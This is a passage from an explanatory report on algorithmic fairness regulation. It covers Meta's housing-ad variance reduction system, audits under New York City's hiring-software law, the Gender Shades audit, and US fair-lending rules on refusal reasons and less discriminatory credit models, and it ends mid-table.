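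For each version, the researchers uploaded a list of 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Each version ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. Meta doesn't report the race of people who see an advertisement, so the researchers chose Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, and inferred viewers' race from their location. They tested six advertisements three times each for race and three times each for sex, which gave 36 pairs.

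Without the VRS, variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 race pairs. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 sex pairs (83%) without the VRS, close to the 84.5% that the settlement required for larger housing advertisements. If real housing advertisements behaved similarly, Meta could have nearly met this target without the VRS. However, the sample was small and the advertisements were not for housing.

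The improvement from the VRS came with an average drop of 9.82% in reach, the number of different people who saw the advertisement. The cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. These figures describe largely the same loss, because a fixed budget that reaches fewer people costs more per person.

The researchers also labelled the hair product advertisement as employment and as credit. Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to both categories in October 2023, according to Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, a post by Meta's vice president of civil rights. The system had much less effect there:

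| Label | Share of impressions shown to Black users |
|---|---|
| None (no VRS) | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The researchers estimated the eligible ratio for Black users at 42%, so variance under the employment and credit labels stayed above 10%. The target was binding only for housing, which suggests that having an enforceable number mattered more than Meta's decision to use the technology. However, the comparison involves one advertisement and three audiences.

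### Limits of the experiment

The main difficulty was estimating the eligible ratio, which only Meta knows. Imana and colleagues used the average delivery ratio of the advertisements that ran with the VRS as their estimate. This is partly circular, because advertisements will tend to be close to their own average whether or not it matches the true eligible ratio. The researchers separately calculated that 43% of the people on their lists whom Meta had matched to real accounts were Black, which supports the estimate.

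The two versions of each advertisement also went to different people so that they would not compete in the same auctions. Some of the difference between the versions could therefore come from rival advertisers, although repeating each test on three audiences reduces this risk. The campaigns were small, with about 1,500 impressions each, and covered one state and two racial groups. The direction of the results is more convincing than the exact percentages, which could differ for a large housing campaign.

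Meta's own page about the VRS contains no reply to the study. As of July 2026, its latest update was from December 2023.

### What the target allows

Imana and colleagues identify three ways to meet the target without giving more people access to opportunities. The first is possible because variance is calculated from impressions. Showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives each sex half the impressions. If their eligible ratios are also equal, the variance is zero. The researchers recommend calculating variance from reach, the number of distinct people shown the advertisement.

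Coverage has a similar weakness, because an advertisement with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. Meta could leave the largest campaigns uncorrected and still meet the target. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers analysed nearly 33,000 political advertisements, for which Meta publishes data. The target for race allows 19% of larger advertisements to exceed a variance of 10%. If these were the largest 19% of the political sample, they would account for 78.9% of its impressions.

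This calculation assumes that spending on housing advertisements follows the same pattern as spending on political ones. It shows only what the target permits, and there is no evidence that Meta chose its exceptions this way. The paired campaigns could not have revealed such a choice, because they were all small. The reviewer could have detected it, because Meta provided the number of impressions and the variance for every advertisement the reviewer checked. Setting separate coverage targets for small and large campaigns would remove most of the opportunity to choose exceptions this way.

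The remaining problem is levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. The target sets no minimum for total impressions or reach. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both groups being compared lost reach. In a fifth, one group lost a lot of reach without a corresponding gain for the other.

How harmful levelling down is depends on what the advertisement offers. Suppose 600 white and 300 Black people see an advertisement for one flat, and each has the same chance of getting it. The chance that it goes to a Black applicant is one in three. If the system cuts the white audience to 300, that chance rises to one in two, although no additional Black person has seen the advertisement. Levelling down can therefore redistribute an opportunity that only one person can have. If the advertisement is for a mortgage open to everyone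 who qualifies, one person's success does not exclude another, so showing it to fewer white people reduces the number who benefit without helping anyone else.

### Was the extra cost necessary?

To test whether another method could do better, Imana and colleagues split the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared the combined results with a single $20 campaign under the VRS, again in 36 pairs. In the vast majority of comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in each group. It also cost less per person reached.

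A simple alternative performed better on these measures, which is good evidence that part of the loss came from Meta's implementation. The researchers also claim that the higher costs and lower reach are not inherent in the settlement's goals, but their experiment only partly supports this stronger claim. They acknowledge that splitting money equally does not guarantee an equal split of impressions. Moreover, the settlement's standard is the eligible ratio, which was 42% Black and 58% white for these audiences. An alternative would have to meet that standard to show that the same fairness is possible at a lower cost.

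The researchers told Meta to maximise the campaigns' clicks, but compared the methods by the number of people reached. An advertiser who pays for clicks might accept a smaller audience if more of its members click. Reach is arguably the better measure of access to housing, because people cannot apply for a home they have not heard about.

Advertisers could not easily split their budgets by race and sex themselves, because many don't know the race of the people they target, and the settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options that directly describe protected characteristics. Meta could split the budgets for them, using the race estimates it already makes. Advertisers would find this easier to understand than hidden changes to bids, but explicitly allocating ad spending by race and sex could raise its own legal objections.

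Meta could also keep both the VRS and its fairness target. Imana and colleagues suggest changing how the auction sets prices so that the company shares the cost, or requiring that the system not reduce total impressions.

### After court oversight

The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta still runs the VRS or meets the old targets. As of July 2026, Meta's page about the system did not mention the end of oversight. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviewer reports, the latest dated October 2024 and revised that December.

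The restrictions on advertisers have lasted longer. Meta still barred housing, employment and financial advertisers in the US from choosing an audience by sex or postcode, according to *Special Ad Categories*, its page for software developers updated in May 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies, recorded that Meta's help pages still described the special categories on 30 August. But these rules govern targeting, so delivery can remain skewed even when advertisers follow all of them.

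Outsiders can still test Meta's ad delivery without the company's cooperation. Imana and colleagues used only tools available to ordinary advertisers, and their original 36 pairs of advertisements had a total budget of $1,440. Repeating the experiment would show whether the housing label still changes who sees an advertisement.

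## New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish figures on how certain hiring software treats men, women and racial groups. The law does not prohibit any particular result, whereas Meta's housing settlement set a numerical target and had an outside reviewer verify that it was met. The law relies on publicity instead, on the theory that applicants could avoid employers with biased tools and employers would demand fairer ones. Researchers who studied the law's first 16 months could not tell whether hiring had become fairer, partly because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

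### What employers must do

The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) contains the detailed rules, which cover software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion. The rules apply only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people.

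Whether the law applies therefore depends on how the employer uses the software as well as on the software itself. The law applies if an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each, but not if it gives the score 40%, an interview 45% and a test 15%.

Before using a covered tool, an employer needs an audit less than a year old. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer must then publish:

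- the date of the audit and the date it began using the tool;
- the source of the data;
- the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two;
- the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, but do not have to offer them another way to be assessed.

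The law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results, as Cooley's *NYC Releases FAQ on City’s AEDT Law* (2023) points out. An employer can publish very poor results and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day are for missing audits and notices.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The selection rate here is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio compares it with the rate for the most selected group:

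$$\text{Impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women, the women's impact ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67.

US employment guidance has long used a ratio of 0.8 as a warning level. Under this four-fifths rule, quoted in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), federal agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring method disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. In the example, the tool would have to shortlist 24% of women to reach 0.8. The rule is only a rough guide, since an employer may be able to justify a lower ratio, and a higher one does not rule out discrimination. New York adopted the ratio calculation but not the 0.8 threshold.

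The impact ratio also depends on using selection rates rather than rejection rates. If a tool selects 99% of group A and 90% of group B, the ratio is 0.91 and the tool passes the four-fifths rule, although it rejects people in group B ten times as often as people in group A.

### Small groups and missing data

Impact ratios for small groups are unreliable. In an example audit from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in this group, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but must still report the group's size and selection rate.

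The ratio can be above 0.8 even when the difference between groups is probably real. In the same example, the tool selected 52% of 797 white applicants and 44% of 390 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.84. The eight-point gap has a margin of error of about six points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Using the group with the highest selection rate as the standard causes another problem, because that group may rank first by chance. Suppose a tool treats everyone alike by selecting applicants with a coin toss, and each of the 14 combinations of sex and race has 12 applicants. There is about a 65% chance that at least one group will have nine or more people selected. If that happens, any group with exactly six selected will have a ratio of 0.67 or lower.

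Missing demographic data add more uncertainty. The city's example leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all of them were Black and the tool had rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 out of 640, and their ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If it had instead selected all 250, Black applicants would have a higher selection rate than white applicants.

Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to real audits. Of the 116 they collected, all published by November 2024, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where the number of these applicants was known, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which the researchers considered unlikely. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the figure was 28%.

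### What an audit can miss

The required calculations do not measure whether a tool identifies good candidates. With enough applicants, the coin-tossing tool would have impact ratios close to 1 and pass easily. If 30% of one group and 20% of another were qualified, a tool that selected every qualified applicant and no one else would have a ratio of 0.67. The example of tax audits in two regions shows the same conflict between equal selection rates and accuracy.

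The audits also do not test robustness. A CV-ranking tool could have excellent impact ratios and still be easy to fool with hidden keywords. The law does not require an explanation of why the tool rejected a particular person, either. The notice to applicants must identify the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, but an applicant cannot tell from a term like "communication skills" what lowered their score.

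For tools that produce scores, auditors calculate the share of each group above the median score of all applicants. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers choose their own cut-offs, which may be much higher. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores, with means a fifth of a standard deviation apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other will be above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, the shares become about 12% and 8%, and the ratio falls to 0.70.

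Auditors have considerable freedom in choosing data. Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the law lets auditors exclude some historical data, such as data from certain periods, as long as they disclose the exclusion. They may also use test data when there is too little real data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores were computer-generated random numbers, which cannot show how a tool treats real people.

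### Why silence is not a violation

Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), studied how many employers had published audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

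The 95% of employers for which the students found no audit may or may not have broken the law. Some may not use such software, or may give its output too little weight for the law to apply. Others may be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or hiding an unfavourable audit. Some may have published reports that the students did not find. An outsider cannot tell which explanation applies, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

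Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ. The students did not submit applications and would have missed notices that employers sent by email. The larger limitation is that the number of employers that should have published an audit is unknown. Even a search of every employer's website could not produce a compliance rate without that number.

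### Which results get published

The students' searches produced 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. In the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The second figure counts audits, not ratios, and an audit may contain dozens of ratios but needs only one below 0.8 to be counted, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. Some low ratios will also be due to chance in small groups.

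Employers have a reason to withhold bad results. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fines for not publishing could reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit that used the published figures could cost more. Auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the researchers could not establish why. The published audits may therefore make hiring software look fairer than it is.

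For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Auditors had great difficulty getting data, because the law places duties on employers while the software companies often hold the data. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city's rules prohibit this. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women. One interviewee said that a dishonest auditor could easily choose records that would give "stellar results".

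The interviews cover only the law's first months. Some of the people interviewed earn money from audits, but this gave them a reason to praise the system, which makes their criticism more credible.

### The city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same group. When the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the responsible department.

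Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits. The comparison shows that the city overlooked possible defects in published audits, but not how many other companies should have published one.

The city replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. That lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because complaints often go to the wrong office and applicants cannot tell whether the law covers a tool. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt expect enforcement to improve, though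 their firm sells these audits and would benefit if it did.

### Did hiring change?

One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also describes employers becoming more cautious. This caution does not establish that hiring became fairer, because recruiters may be more or less biased than the software they replace, and the law requires no figures on recruiters' decisions.

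Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare audits over time. Of the 25 reports they found from 2023, only 13 had a counterpart from 2024. Some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, and others used newer data. Reports often did not identify the software version, so a better ratio could reflect an improved product, different applicants or a different choice of data. Some employers had also replaced the old report at the same web address, so those audits could be compared only if someone had kept a copy.

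### The Gender Shades audit

An earlier audit provides better evidence that publishing results can change products. In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, classified faces as male or female. Their study, *Gender Shades*, found that the software made the most errors on darker-skinned women. They sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and named them publicly the following February.

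Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, report a repeat of the test in August 2018, using the same set of photographs. All three companies had released new versions, and the gap in error rates between the best- and worst-served groups had narrowed:

| Product | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
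| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, depending on the product, and overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points. The low error rates for lighter-skinned men hardly changed, so the companies improved fairness without reducing accuracy for the group they already served best. Statements by IBM and Microsoft suggest that more diverse training data contributed.

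Face analysis was improving generally, so some of this progress might have happened without the first audit. To check, Raji and Buolamwini also tested software from two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's was wrong for 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's for 22.5%, so the problem persisted in the industry. But nobody had run the same test on those products in 2017, so they might have improved just as quickly from a worse starting point. Two companies are also a small comparison group.

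Other evidence suggests that the audit had an effect. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their updates, and all three new versions appeared within seven months of the companies receiving the results. The audit probably made the companies act sooner, but the data are not enough to determine how much of the improvement it caused. The companies might also have adapted their products to this type of test. They did not have the photographs, but the published study described how to assemble a similar set.

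Gender Shades had several advantages over New York's audits. Independent researchers chose the test, used the same photographs for every product, and named competing companies that could fix their own software. In New York, employers hire the auditors and publish results based on different data, often for software that another company controls.

### The case for disclosure

Wright and colleagues think the law has done some good despite its flaws, because it can make employers measure what their software does and discuss whether they need it. One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues compared it to a first pancake, which usually turns out badly but makes the later ones better. Others said clients had begun to document their AI systems and let more staff contribute to decisions about them.

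Disclosure also avoids some problems of a fixed limit. If the city required a ratio of at least 0.8 for every group, a tool that treated everyone alike could fail because of a few small groups. Employers could also pass by adjusting cut-offs without making the software better at identifying qualified people. Publishing the figures lets regulators and courts consider the circumstances.

This defence assumes that people can find and use the figures. Trained students often failed to find them in half an hour, and none of the reports they collected explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Employers also have a reason to hide the figures, because published figures can be used in court. Legal protection for employers that publish would reduce that incentive, but also the pressure to fix a biased tool.

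Both groups of researchers recommend a central public collection of audits. Wright and colleagues would also extend the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer gives the result. An employer that used such a tool without filing an audit would then clearly be violating the law, but the city would still need a way to find out that the employer used one.

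Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that Illinois requires notice of AI use in employment decisions and also prohibits using it in a discriminatory way, under amendments to its human rights law in effect since January 2026.

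## Consumer lending: reasons for refusal and fairer credit models

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a US lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant specific reasons, which New York City's hiring law does not require of employers. The lender must also avoid unlawful discrimination. Both duties apply to the lender's credit model, which estimates the chance that an applicant will default, or fail to repay. Until 2026, the regulation under the Act also covered unintentional discrimination, which gave lenders a reason to look for fairer models. The federal regulator has removed that provision, but the duty to give reasons remains.

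### The duty to give reasons

Under Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, a lender's statement "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" for the refusal (quoted in CFPB, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, 2022). Telling applicants that their score was too low is not enough. The reasons must be factors the model actually scored, even if applicants cannot see why a factor such as the age of their car matters. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against them.

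Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination, since lenders who must explain a decision have to think about its basis. The notices also let applicants correct mistakes and learn how to improve their credit.

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot give accurate reasons for refusing credit. It also warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them. A second circular, in 2023, dealt with lenders that use standard checklists of reasons alongside AI models. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

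The agency withdrew its interpretation, but the Act and the regulation still apply. They make no exception for complicated models, so a lender that cannot identify the real reasons for a refusal still has a legal problem. It is less clear how thoroughly the lender must now check a post hoc explanation before relying on it.

### Unintended discrimination and the 2026 rule

ECOA prohibits lenders from treating applicants differently because of race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Most lenders therefore leave race and sex out of their models, but other inputs can act as proxies. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), an audit of about 80,000 personal loans from a large US platform, notes that such models can still inadvertently favour certain groups.

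Disparate impact is the legal term for a neutral practice that disadvantages a group without adequate justification. Regulation B had recognised it since 1977 as the "effects test". CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule issued on 22 April 2026, removes the test and states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule's effective date is 21 July 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress from its audit office.

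The rule carries out a presidential order of April 2025 that directed agencies to stop using disparate impact. The CFPB adopted it as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it, as Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports. The agency says the change makes lenders' obligations consistent with the statute. The old regulation had relied on the Act's legislative history for the effects test, so the dispute is partly over whether that history can support a duty the Act's text does not spell out. The National Consumer Law Center replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that Congress, courts and regulators had consistently accepted the test for 50 years.

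Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the agency (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

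The Federal Trade Commission also stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). But the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows such claims, and states have their own laws. New Jersey's disparate-impact rules took effect in late 2025, though mortgage lenders have sued to block them (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). Lenders that operate nationally therefore still have legal reasons to look for unintended discrimination, though weaker ones than in 2024.

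### How a prediction becomes a reason

To write the notice, a lender works out which inputs raised the applicant's predicted risk and translates them into plain reasons, such as "too many recent missed payments". Official guidance discourages listing more than four reasons, so the lender has to rank the inputs.

A common way to rank them is with Shapley values, which come from game theory and share a prediction among a model's inputs. The calculation starts with a comparison applicant and replaces that person's values with the refused applicant's, one feature at a time. Each feature receives the change in the prediction that follows its replacement. The change can depend on which features came before, so the method averages over every possible order. For feature *i* among *n* features:

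$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all features, and *S* is a set of features that does not contain *i*. *v*(*S*) is the prediction when the features in *S* have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the comparison applicant's. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the two applicants' predictions.

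Suppose a lender uses this invented model and refuses anyone whose predicted default risk is above 10%:

$$\text{Risk in \%} = 2 + 0.05U + M + 0.05\,UM + 0.5\,(10 - H)$$

*U* is the percentage of the credit card limit in use, *M* the number of missed payments and *H* the length of the credit history in years, up to ten. An applicant who uses 80% of the limit, has missed two payments and has four years of history gets a risk of 19%. The next table compares this person with an average applicant and with someone the lender barely approved:

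| | Average applicant | Barely approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Card limit in use | 20% | 70% |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 |
| Credit history | 5 years | 2 years |
| Predicted risk | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| Shapley value of card use | +7.5 points | +1.0 point |
| Shapley value of missed payments | +3.5 points | +9.5 points |
| Shapley value of credit history | +0.5 points | −1.0 point |

In the middle column, raising card use from 20% to 80% adds six points if the person has missed one payment and nine if they have missed two, an average of 7.5. Credit history has the same effect in any order because nothing else in the formula depends on it.

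Compared with the average applicant, the main reason for the refusal is high card use. Compared with applicants who were barely approved, the main reason is missed payments, and the applicant's credit history is an advantage. Both sets of values account exactly for the model's arithmetic, but the first explains why the applicant is riskier than usual, and the second explains why the applicant fell short of people who just qualified.

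According to *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), the official commentary on Regulation B permits both comparisons, as well as other methods that give substantially similar results. The two named comparisons can themselves disagree, as they do here, so a lender could choose the one that produces the less awkward letter.

The choice also affects how useful the letter is. If the applicant reduced card use to 20%, the predicted risk would fall to 10%, just low enough for approval. A letter citing missed payments would be accurate but would not help someone who wants to reapply soon, because past missed payments can't be undone.

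### Testing explanation tools

Real credit models may have hundreds of features. An exact calculation would have to cover every combination of them, so software estimates the values. SHAP is the most popular package for this.

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford tested how well such explanation tools work, as Blattner and colleagues describe. Using a representative sample of US consumers' credit records from 2009 to 2017, the researchers built four models, ranging from a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) to a neural network with hundreds of features. Seven companies applied their own explanation tools to these models, and the researchers added open-source ones. In the test of refusal reasons, each tool explained the refusals of 3,000 people whose predicted default risk exceeded 10%.

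Nobody knew the true reasons for each refusal, so the researchers checked the tools indirectly:

- They looked for people who resembled a refused applicant on the features a tool had named. If those features mattered, the model should refuse most of these people too.
- They changed the named features in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They compared the fall with the effect of changing random features, or features closely correlated with the named ones.

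Some tools passed both tests on simple and complex models, while others did no better than random choice. All the high-fidelity tools used a form of SHAP and picked the features that added most to the applicant's risk. Tools that ignored the sign of the SHAP value, or used a version of LIME, worked on simple models but performed poorly on complex ones. Ignoring the sign is a mistake because a feature that strongly helped the applicant can then appear among the reasons for refusal. The good tools mostly gave the same reasons, especially after the researchers grouped related features, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late.

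The researchers also asked whether a refused applicant could qualify within a year by following a tool's advice. For complex models, changing the few features identified by even the best tools was often not enough. The applicant would have had to change many features, or a few by an unrealistic amount. Each feature has only a small effect in such a model, so four reasons leave out much of what drove the decision. Blattner and colleagues do not regard this as an argument against complex models. They point out that advice on what would change the outcome depends on cause and effect, which nobody can learn from credit records alone.

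The tests did not cover the letters that applicants receive. The credit bureau had hidden the exact names of the features, so the researchers could not check how lenders translate them into reasons. Lenders often prefer to word the reasons broadly, partly to avoid revealing how their models work, so a letter can be vague even when the calculation behind it is faithful.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

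In a disparate-impact case, a lender could defend a model that disadvantaged a group by showing that it served a legitimate business need. The defence failed if another model, known as a less discriminatory alternative, could meet that need with less disparity. Early in 2025 the CFPB was still pressing lenders to look for such alternatives. A law firm writing on LexBlog called a supervisory report from that period the agency's clearest direction yet on the subject.

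The traditional search for a fairer model identifies the features that contribute most to the gap between groups, then removes or alters them. Blattner and colleagues tested this by following the companies' advice to drop a few features. Fairness did not improve significantly, and the models became much worse at predicting default. This is probably because other features contain some of the same information about group membership, but none fully replaces the information about risk that the dropped features provided.

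Automated searches did better. Joint optimisation, for example, adds a fairness penalty to the loss that training tries to reduce:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,D(\theta)$$

*D* is the gap between groups, and λ sets how much weight the gap gets. Retraining with a larger λ gives a fairer and usually less accurate model, so models trained with a series of values give an estimate of the Pareto frontier. Adversarial debiasing instead trains a second model to predict an applicant's group from the credit score, and adjusts the credit model to make that prediction harder. Like Amsterdam's reweighting, both methods need group data only during training. Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally don't record applicants' race and have to estimate it, as Meta does.

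These invented results show the kind of choice a lender then has. AUC is the chance that the model gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random person who repays:

| Model | AUC | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (λ = 0) | 0.740 | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |
| B (small λ) | 0.737 | 59% | 49% | 0.83 |
| C (large λ) | 0.715 | 57% | 53% | 0.93 |

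Whether B is a legal alternative to A depends on how much accuracy the law requires a lender to give up. Under the old official commentary on Regulation B, the test was whether the lender's need "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by means with a less disparate impact. "As well" suggests that the lender need not accept any loss of accuracy, but "reasonably" suggests that a trivial loss should not rule out an alternative.

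### The Upstart monitorship

This question divided the lending company Upstart and its outside monitor. Banks decide on personal loans using Upstart's model, which considers education and employment as well as credit records. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart had quoted a higher price to a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, than to an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the group's conclusions. That December the company, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed that the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax would examine the model. The firm could recommend changes but not order them.

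Relman Colfax, the monitor, published four reports between 2021 and 2024 under the title *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*. The firm found that the model approved Black applicants at a lower rate than white applicants, and it looked for alternative models that would narrow the gap. The final report, in March 2024, described an impasse over whether the alternatives performed well enough. The monitor proposed accepting a fairer model if its performance fell within the range of statistical uncertainty around the original's. Upstart did not accept that a model with lower measured accuracy would serve its business needs equally well, and the monitorship ended without agreement.

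The monitor's approach has a sound basis. If model A's AUC in the table above is uncertain by ±0.008, A might do no better than B on next year's applicants. A lender that insists on A would then be harming Black applicants to keep an advantage that may not exist.

However, overlapping ranges are a weak test of whether two models differ. A lender tests both models on the same past loans, so they make many of the same errors, and a small difference between them can be well established even when each model's AUC is uncertain. The range also narrows as the test set grows, so with enough data the monitor's rule would reject B even if its loss in AUC stayed the same. And if each fairer model became the baseline for the next comparison, several small losses could add up to a large one.

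Measuring the loss in money would be clearer. If B led to 40 more defaults per 10,000 loans and each default cost the lender $5,000, the extra cost would be $20 per loan. Upstart and its critics might still disagree about whether $20 is reasonable, but they would no longer be arguing about the width of a margin of error.

### Limits of the search

A search can also find an alternative that only looks fairer. Suppose a lender trains 100 models with the same true approval gap, and the error in each measured gap has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the model with the smallest measured gap will appear nearly four points fairer than it is. Errors are related when models are trained on the same records, which makes this overstatement smaller but does not eliminate it. The lender has to test the chosen model on data not used in the search.

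In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas argue that a purely numerical definition of such an algorithm fails when no data held out from training are available, so the law has to rely on a judgment of reasonableness. They also prove that finding the model with the least disparity at a given level of performance is computationally hard in general, and that base rates limit which combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible.

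As in the tax-audit example, when base rates differ, equal selection rates force some errors, but the number can be small. If 8% of one group and 16% of another would default, and the second group makes up a quarter of applicants, equal approval rates would require wrong decisions on at least 8% of that quarter, or 2% of all applicants. A credit model that already makes far more mistakes than this has room to change who bears them without losing overall accuracy. Laufer and colleagues likewise conclude that the limits are weak and that searches that take little computation can often find useful alternatives.

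Missing repayment data may be the larger obstacle. A fairer model will often approve people whom the old one refused, and past loans contain little evidence about whether those people would repay. To measure the new model's accuracy, the lender would have to lend to some of them.

### Are simpler models worse?

A lender could avoid much of the difficulty with explanations by using an interpretable model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that such models are often as accurate as more complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features, as credit records do. Many models tend to be about equally accurate on such data, and a large set of good models is likely to contain a simple one. In Rudin's example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and past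 offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts.

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan reach a result less favourable to simple models in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019). They call a model simple if it puts people with different true prospects into the same category, for instance by ignoring a feature. They assume that one group is disadvantaged, meaning that its members are less common among people with better prospects, and that people with the same features have the same prospects whatever their group. Under these assumptions, they prove that for every simple model there is a more complex one that is both more efficient and more equitable.

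The following invented applicants satisfy their assumptions. Group D is the disadvantaged one:

| Type of applicant | Chance of repaying | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit history, steady income | 98% | 300 | 100 |
| Short credit history, steady income | 94% | 100 | 50 |
| Long credit history, irregular income | 80% | 150 | 100 |
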